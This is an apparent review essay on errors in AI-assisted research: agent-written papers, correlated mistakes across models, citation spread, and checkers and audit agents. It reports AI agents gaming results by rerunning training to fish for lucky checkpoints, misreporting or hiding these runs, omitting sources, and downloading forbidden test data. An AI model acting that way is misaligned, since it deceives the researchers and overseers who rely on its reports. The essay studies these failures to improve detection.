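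No paper met all three conditions, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete. But newer models did much better on integrity than their predecessors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 11 passes, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had 4, compared with none for Opus 5. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

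### Reporting the best of many runs

Selection after the fact also occurs in newer systems than those in which Luo and colleagues found it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on graphics chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI judged the results against a method that humans had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

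Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the evaluators adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Both write-ups reported better results than these because the models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

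Even models that probably knew the human method from training data did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method, but did not say where the idea came from. The same model had the best integrity record in *Into the Unknown*, so a good result on one test of honesty does not guarantee a good result on another.

### Honest reports of weak research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found almost the opposite. The group, which includes both researchers who catalogued data leakage, took questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. It gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of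 1 to 6.

The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. They were much worse at interpreting the results. In one project, an agent had to design a detector that warns when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Such a conclusion may do as much harm as a false discovery if it persuades other researchers to give up on a good idea.

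AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human authors. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent its whole budget in about two days, but its paper had similar faults.

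The team searched the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their results, caught all five errors.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a clean record here, but it had failed the integrity check on all 15 papers in *Into the Unknown*. The checks differed, as Kirgis and colleagues were looking for hidden or misrepresented results, while Lee and colleagues also failed papers for any mismatch with the code. The instruction to double-check probably helped too. The grades are weak evidence about research in general because they cover only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. However, the AI reviewers also judged the papers unfavorably.

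### Inability, carelessness or reward hacking?

A wrong claim in an agent's paper can have several causes. The agent may be unable to do the research, or to recognise that it has failed. It may do the research properly but report it carelessly. Or it may be reward hacking, for instance by exploiting random variation to get a better score. The cause affects whether better models will fix the problem. More capable models should fail at fewer studies, and software that copies numbers directly from result files into the paper would prevent many careless errors. Reward hacking could persist or become harder to notice, because a more capable model is better at finding ways to raise its score.

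The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied are the clearest cases of inability. Carelessness probably explains much of *Into the Unknown*, where numbers often came from the wrong place but agents almost never typed in fake results. Even a false claim of completed work can be an honest mistake, as with Fable 5's faulty check. Researchers could test whether carelessness is the cause by counting how many of the errors made the results look better, since careless errors should make them look worse about as often.

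The evidence for reward hacking is strongest in InnovationEval, because the models recorded that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores. Owen and Bye consider reward hacking likely but leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The experiment by Yang and colleagues also suggests that inability and carelessness don't fully explain the models' behavior. Without pressure to finish, the models did no better at the impossible tasks but hid what they had made up far less often.

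### Why agents do best where checking is cheap

AI systems also produced some of the most important research of 2026, especially in mathematics. By July, Anthropic's Fable model had helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the process. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which would make reversal impossible. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to be found by brute-force search.

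In November OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Readers do not need to trust the AI or see how it worked, but they still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

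A quick and reliable check also lets an agent that usually fails solve a problem by trying many times. Suppose an agent gets a problem right once in every 1,000 attempts on average. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one correct answer, and a perfect checker will pick it out. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, it will pass about five correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. The rarer the correct answers are, the more accurate the checker must be. Developers can also use a reliable checker in training, to reward the model automatically for correct work.

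Agents do well on other tasks with a clear score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost. But in *Into the Unknown*, where the same model wrote papers about questions that have no score, only 4 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check.

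Agents can misread their own results even when their work is scored. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. On a chip-design task, the figures were 29% and 52%. In a competition with a reliable final measurement, such mistakes mostly waste time, because a method that is not faster will not win. An open-ended study may have no such measurement, so the mistakes can end up in the paper.

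Automatic scores can also be unreliable. In InnovationEval, models could raise their automatic score by repeating their training runs. Laboratory measurements can mislead as well. Ding and colleagues recall that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new compounds, and that other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

There is no easy way to check the answers to many research questions, including many in alignment research. An expert has to study the work closely to judge whether a detector is impossible, or whether an experiment supports a broad conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues could evaluate only two projects because each needed specialists and days of review.

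## How one error reaches many studies

An error in one paper can spread when other researchers cite the paper, when they use AI models that make the same mistake, or when later models learn from the published text. Researchers have measured citation errors and the mistakes that models share, but how much harm published errors do as training data is still mostly a matter of theory.

### Citations that outlast the evidence

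Few researchers check every source they cite, so a claim can gain authority through repetition alone. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how a belief about a muscle disease had gained authority this way. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes his three mechanisms. Authors ignore papers that contradict the belief, papers with no data of their own repeat it, and a hypothesis comes to be stated as fact as one paper cites another.

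The same article reports this pattern in research on an operation that removes bowel cancer after it has spread to the lungs. The 51 follow-up studies it examined cited one another heavily, but only two citations went to a paper that questioned whether the operation works. The article's tone is not neutral (it describes a "feeding frenzy of mutual citation"), and citation counts cannot show why the other authors left that paper out. Still, a reader who judged the operation by the number of supportive papers would have overestimated the evidence for it.

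Citations can also misreport their source. *MyCites* describes a check of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all, and in another 11.1%, readers could interpret the article differently, sometimes as meaning the opposite. If five papers in a row each took a claim from the one before, and each citation had a 7.2% chance of being unsupported, there would be a 31% chance that at least one was unsupported.

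Retraction often fails to stop a false claim from spreading. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on bias in AI-run research, cites evidence that retracted papers are still cited approvingly. For example, the cancer microbiome data were apparently used in a new study five months after the retraction.

AI tools have not been much help in identifying unreliable papers. Chauhan cites a 2025 test in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned a problem. In another test, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. These models are now old, and a model without access to a list of retractions cannot identify a retraction made after its training.

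Chauhan also worries about "replication laundering", in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it, and the claim reappears as a confirmed finding. This is plausible, but Chauhan has no direct evidence that it happens.

### Separate programmers, common mistakes

Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program, run all the versions and use the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

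Each program was very reliable, but the programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is at the corner. Students at both universities made the common mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

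About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes one-off faults more easily, so a larger proportion of the remaining faults are shared.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests.

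| | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests that two or more programs should fail, if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Tests that two or more programs did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI programs seem closer to independence than they are because one of them failed 10,469 tests, which greatly increases the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the programs in Pascal, joint failures were 155 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

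The programs that failed at least one test formed 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. In 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agents. The main cause was again a geometry error. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a much smaller one would contain them.

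### How often do language models share mistakes?

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a wider test of twelve models on 224 programming tasks. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

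Tests on factual questions also show that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of over 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about two to seven percentage points.

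*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Researchers who average numerical answers have a similar problem. If every pair of N answers has an error correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent answers:

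N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty such answers are only as informative as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that figure above 1.7. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so choosing unrelated models would not have helped much.

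People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research and presumably from different questions. At a correlation of 0.2, thirty people would be equivalent to 4.4 independent forecasters.

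These experiments show that two researchers who consult different models may well get the same wrong answer. They don't show how often such answers end up in papers, and none of them followed a mistake from one published study to another.

### Do stronger models agree more in their mistakes?

In the 2025 data, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

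Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Accurate models agree often just because they are often right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of the questions if they were independent. If they also chose randomly among the wrong options, they would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is 0.57. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that similarity increased with ability.

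AI review of AI work is less reliable when the reviewer shares the mistakes of the model it reviews. Goel and colleagues had models grade answers without an answer key, and the graders favoured models that made the same mistakes as they did. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice tests of the same material, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

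Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend, because two good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. If the key is wrong for 3% of questions, up to three in ten apparent errors could be right answers for a model that scores 90%, but at most three in forty for a model that scores 60%. The study of numerical estimates checked for this and found that suspect keys were not the main source of the shared errors. Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend either, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on them.

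Stronger models agree more in their mistakes, but this does not mean that they make more mistakes together. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can both be wrong on at most 10% of questions, whereas two that are each right 60% of the time could both be wrong on 40%. However, the errors that stronger models still make are harder to expose by asking another model.

### When every model is wrong

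*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. Or all three might be right on a quarter of the questions, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest, so that at least one model is always right. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

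The question format also matters. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked the same questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. With only a few options, at least one model among dozens will probably guess the right answer. Most research questions have no list of options, so the second result is the better guide to research.

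Some of the 17 failures in mathematics may not be real. The best model scored only 83.6% on these problems, which is lower than developers usually report, and Chen notes that the automatic grader may penalise wordy answers. However, all 18 models in a programming test also failed the same five of 63 problems, and Chen judged those answers by running the code. Recent models therefore still fail on some of the same problems, though the counts are small and do not show whether agreement in mistakes has continued to rise with ability.

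### Fears of a scientific monoculture

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in a 2024 *Nature* paper that widespread use of AI could make science a monoculture. Crockett explained the comparison that year in a *Scientific American* interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. Growing a single crop is efficient, but one disease can destroy the whole crop. If many research fields rely on the same AI model, one fault in it can affect them all.

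Messeri and Crockett expect two kinds of monoculture. In a "monoculture of knowing", scientists concentrate on the questions that AI tools can answer. In a "monoculture of the knower", AI replaces people whose different backgrounds might have helped them notice a false assumption. Either could make errors last longer. Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher exposed the mirror-image protein structures because they were independently working on a related protein. A field in which everybody asked the same model what to study might have had no such group.

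There is some evidence that research questions are narrowing. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues that found that fields concentrate on fewer topics as they adopt AI. That analysis concerns choice of topic, so it does not show that errors survive longer. Variety among people is also a limited safeguard, since Knight and Leveson's students had studied subjects from astronomy to management and still made the same mistakes. The low correlations among human forecasters are better support for Messeri and Crockett's view.

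### Errors that return as training data

The best-known case of an error passing from the literature into language models is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not describe any real technique. It seems to have begun when somebody digitised articles from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software read across the gap and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian researchers, probably through mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. (Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.)

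In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology gave language models passages that might continue with the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3 supplied the phrase but older models did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By then the phrase had appeared in about twenty papers. Some of their authors may have got it from an AI model, in which case the error had passed from papers into models and back into papers.

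The phrase did little damage, and people noticed it because it makes no sense. A wrong measurement or a false claim about a drug could spread the same way and look ordinary, and nobody knows how many have. Errors that many papers repeat are probably the most likely to reappear in AI output, because models learn best what appears often in their training data.

Jeannot fears that a flawed result could shape the hypotheses and experiments that later models propose, so that research drifts from reality without any single step seeming to be at fault. Chauhan cites experiments on "model collapse" published by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, as do Thais and colleagues. In these experiments, models trained on text from earlier models gradually lost the rare cases in the original data. Chauhan compares these rare cases to failed replications and careful qualifications, which might disappear from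 the literature in the same way. The comparison is loose, because libraries keep the old papers and laboratories add new measurements, so science does not rely only on its own output.

### Does an AI pipeline double publication bias?

Chauhan tries to put a number on the danger. Journals publish positive results more readily than null results (those that find no effect), so the literature makes hypotheses look more successful than they are. *Dead Science Walking* measures this as a gap:

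gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% of studies look successful. A large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. This calculation is too harsh because it treats every failed replication as a false hypothesis, but the gap is surely large.

An AI system then handles this literature in three stages, and Chauhan gives each a multiplier for how much it increases the bias. Searching for papers gets 1.4, because searches favour positive results. Writing gets 1.3, because models turn mixed evidence into a confident story. Automated review gets 1.2, because AI reviewers favour fluent and novel claims. Multiplied together, these come to about 2.18, so the pipeline supposedly more than doubles the bias.

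Chauhan chose these multipliers rather than measuring them in a working system. The evidence for them is indirect and sometimes irrelevant. The search multiplier rests partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. That difference is publication bias, which the gap already includes. The review multiplier rests partly on AI judges' tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, which is unrelated to whether a result is positive.

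The definition also guarantees the conclusion, because every multiplier must be at least 1 and so no stage can reduce the bias. Chauhan shows that the product is still 1.52 or 1.33 with lower values, but any multipliers above 1 would produce amplification. If the automated reviewer instead halved the bias, for example by searching for failed replications, the product would be 0.91 and the pipeline would be slightly less biased than the literature.

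The multiplier of 2.18 cannot literally apply to the gap. A difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most 1.79. Chauhan recognises that 0.56 × 2.18 is 1.22 and calls the result an index, not a probability, but then it is unclear what has doubled. Applying the multiplier to the odds would be more natural. In psychology, the odds that a published hypothesis looks successful are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or a share of 96%. The gap then rises from 0.56 to 0.60, an increase of 7%.

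The direction of the effect is still plausible. Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that models make findings sound broader than they are, and a system that reads only published papers cannot learn about unpublished experiments. But the factor of 2.18 is an illustration and should not be quoted as an estimate.

### One repair for everyone, and cheaper checks

Shared tools also have an advantage, because their developers can correct an error once for every user. When the makers of S-Plus tightened its default settings, later air-pollution studies benefited even if the researchers had never heard of the problem. Laboratories using their own scripts would each have had to find and fix their own mistakes.

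A company can replace a faulty language model for millions of users within a day, but it usually cannot remove one particular mistake by editing a line of code, and retraining may introduce others. Fixing the model also does not correct the papers that people wrote with the old one. Researchers would have to repeat those analyses, which is impossible without the original data. Before any of this, somebody must discover the error, which takes longer if every available model makes it.

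Combining models can help even when their errors are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, as the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. Voting could not remove mistakes that most members of a group shared.

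AI could also make replication far more common. Suppose 5% of published findings are wrong, and people have time to repeat one study in fifty. Even if they catch every error in the studies they repeat, they will find only two of every 100 wrong findings. Now suppose an AI system repeats every study, is itself wrong 5% of the time, and has an error correlation of 0.6 with the original work. By the formula for two studies, it will expose about 38 of the 100, which is a good reason to use AI for replication. But the other 62 will appear to have passed an independent check, and researchers may be less inclined to question them.

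## Ways of finding errors in AI-assisted research

Repeating a whole study is slow even with AI, and the repeat may contain the same mistake as the original. Quicker checks look for contradictions between two numbers in a paper, between the paper and the files it is based on, or between a program and a mathematical statement of what it should do. Each check can find only the errors that create a contradiction in the material it examines.

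### Arithmetic checks on the paper alone

Nuijten and colleagues used a program named statcheck to check over 250,000 p-values automatically. Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a standard format, which gives the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and the p-value. The first two determine the third, so statcheck recalculates the p-value and compares it with the printed one. For example, a paper might report t(28) = 2.20, p = .01. The correct two-tailed p-value is about .036, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though statcheck cannot identify which one.

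Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, criticised statcheck and later added figures from its developers' own tests. Among 1,120 statistical results, the program correctly flagged 29 inconsistencies, wrongly flagged 19 results and missed an estimated 27 inconsistencies. It did not recognise 435 of the results. About 60% of its flags were therefore correct, and it caught about half of the inconsistencies. The false alarms do little harm if somebody checks each flag, which takes a minute with a calculator.

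*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a simple check for averages of whole numbers. Suppose 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The 20 scores must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers can produce 3.47. Of the 71 recent psychology articles Brown and Heathers could test, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean.

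The GRIM test works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings are possible, so the test catches about 80% of means that are wrong at random. With 50 answers it catches about half, and with 100 or more it catches none, because every ending is then possible. The test can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the user must know the sample size. For example, a mean of 3.47 is impossible with 20 answers, but it is possible if one of the 20 people skipped the question, because 66/19 = 3.47.

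Neither test can detect a mistake made before the statistics were calculated. If a column of labels slips by one row, the means and p-values will be wrong but still consistent with one another.

### AI systems as reviewers

Language models can examine a paper's reasoning as well as its arithmetic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Combining the systems' reviews helped considerably, bringing the total caught to 93.

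All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to think of something that should be there. Missing omissions is a serious weakness when checking papers by AI agents, because some of those papers leave out unsuccessful experiments.

Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objects to every sentence will catch every error. Some models come close to objecting to everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B answered yes for over 90% of the articles in six of eight journals.

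Stronger models make fewer false criticisms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review unaltered copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel judged their criticisms. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's criticisms were clearly false, except for two open-weight systems. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. The panel judged 30% of the leading systems' mathematical criticisms false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general criticisms.

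A low percentage of false criticisms can still mean a lot of reading. GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and 12 were clearly false. With a more structured prompt, it made 69, and nine were false. The false share rose from 9% to 13%, but authors would have had fewer criticisms to read and fewer false ones.

AI reviewers can also find real mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) examines 26 mathematics and computer science papers that were corrected or retracted because of faulty equations or proofs, 29 in total. It concludes that a single request to a language model would have caught more than half of these errors before submission. But people had already noticed all 29, so the result may not apply to errors that nobody has noticed.

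### Tracing numbers to the right experiment

A reviewer who has an agent's files can check whether the work supports the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this for papers from *Into the Unknown*, the test in which only 21 of 135 agent-written papers passed an integrity check. They wanted to know each number's provenance, meaning which data, code and run produced it.

The team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and six were not in the files at all. After the team adjusted for how it had chosen the sample, numbers from the wrong experiment, metric or run made up about 81% of the unsupported ones.

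For instance, one paper gave its new method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline method. Another presented a single run's result as the average of three. In a third, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line showing that one step had taken 1.57 seconds. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them, so even these were not necessarily invented.

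The obvious automatic check is to search the files for each number in the paper. This check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that most values match one of them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for deliberately altered numbers, 88% also had a match.

They therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number:

1. It collects decimals and percentages from the paper, along with the nearby text or the labels of the table row and column.
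2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how well the words in the paper match the entry's label.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten altered values. The formula is:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words in the paper's context)

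If the paper's context has six words, the entry's label has four and they share three, there are seven distinct words in total and the score is 3 / √(7 × 6) = 0.46. In a real case, a paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and its files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The score was 0.38, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

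Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers. On the 211 results, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The checker was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But the team had deliberately included many certified numbers in the sample, and the checker certified only about 23% of results in the papers as a whole. Most uncertified results were also properly supported, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a mistake. Combining the checker with Claude was more reliable. Of the 129 results that the team had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct.

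The checker's results for some agents also differed from the grades given by the AI judge. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in the four GPT-6 Astra papers it examined and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers, but only 14% in those by Claude Opus 5.5, which the judge had rated almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge looked at only a few numbers in each paper, so Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues would need more hand-labelled numbers to confirm this.

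The checker ignores whole numbers, so it would miss the error if a paper reported ten runs when the agent did nine. It also cannot assess whether an experiment was sound. If data leakage raised a model's accuracy to 99%, the checker could trace that figure to the right run and approve it.

### Auditing the whole record

An agent's full record contains its commands and intermediate results as well as its final files. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step along with the code and data, so that a separate AI "audit agent" can look up the evidence for any claim.

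To test the audit agent, the team took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They measured the agent's performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of altered claims it found. With the full record, the agent scored 0.965 out of 1. With the report alone, it scored 0.268, below the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

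Whether auditors find errors also depends on how a system organises its record. Auditors did less well with the records of two other research systems. In one case, three of six auditors missed an inflated percentage because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. In another, the researchers had deleted a warning that the same data was used to choose a model and to test it, and none of the three auditors noticed.

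The team then gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper that the system had produced. The four with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. The four with only the paper and code found one between them, an average of 0.25. The study was very small and was run by the system's own developers, but the difference is large.

The audit agent also found that the research system, while working on a protein task, had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. The team returned to a saved version from before the download, tightened the restrictions and reran the later work. Without the saved version, they might have had to start over.

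In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar audit on a larger scale. One AI model reads an agent's log and flags possible violations of research integrity, and a model from another company checks them. On 60 runs that experts had annotated, 87% of the system's findings matched an expert's, and the system found 83% of the violations the experts had identified. It found at least one violation in 299 of 300 other runs, with an average of 13 per run. More than half of these violations involved misreported work or exaggerated contributions.

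When the researchers sent such findings to agents that were still working, the average number of violations left at the end of a run fell from 14.9 to 9.4. The model that monitored the agents also helped produce the final count, but a second model checked its findings and searched for violations it had missed.

Audits of this kind require records that outsiders often lack. Ding and colleagues found that most research systems do not come with them. The audits also mainly test whether a report matches the work, so an agent that makes a mistake in an experiment but reports the result accurately may pass.

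### Estimating how many errors remain

None of these checks shows how many errors it missed, but researchers can estimate the number by planting errors deliberately. Suppose they plant 40 errors in a set of papers, and reviewers catch 30 of them (75%) and also find 60 real errors. If the reviewers caught the same share of the real errors, the papers contained 60 / 0.75 = 80 of them, and 20 remain undetected.

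Chance makes this estimate imprecise. The reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted errors, but their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which would leave about 10 to 40 real errors undetected. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 15 of the 60 "real" errors were not errors, the estimated total falls to 45 / 0.75 = 60, with 15 undetected.

The estimate can be far too low if real errors are harder to see than planted ones. Suppose the reviewers catch 75% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones. The 60 real errors they found would then be out of 150, leaving 90 rather than the estimated 20. The reviewers' results would look the same in both cases, so the researchers couldn't tell from them that the estimate was too low.

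Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of changing a "2.25× speed-up" to "2.5×" in one part of a paper while leaving 2.25× in the results. A careful reader can notice the contradiction. If a bug in the analysis had produced the wrong speed-up, the same wrong number would probably appear throughout the paper.

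*sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a manuscript-checking tool whose results on planted errors differed greatly from its results on real papers. The tool caught 67 of 68 planted errors with no false alarms, but these were all invented citation commands or broken cross-references. On 27 real papers, it produced 1,755 findings. An AI judge examined 379 of the most prominent and rated 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from searches for references in online databases, which the planted errors had not tested.

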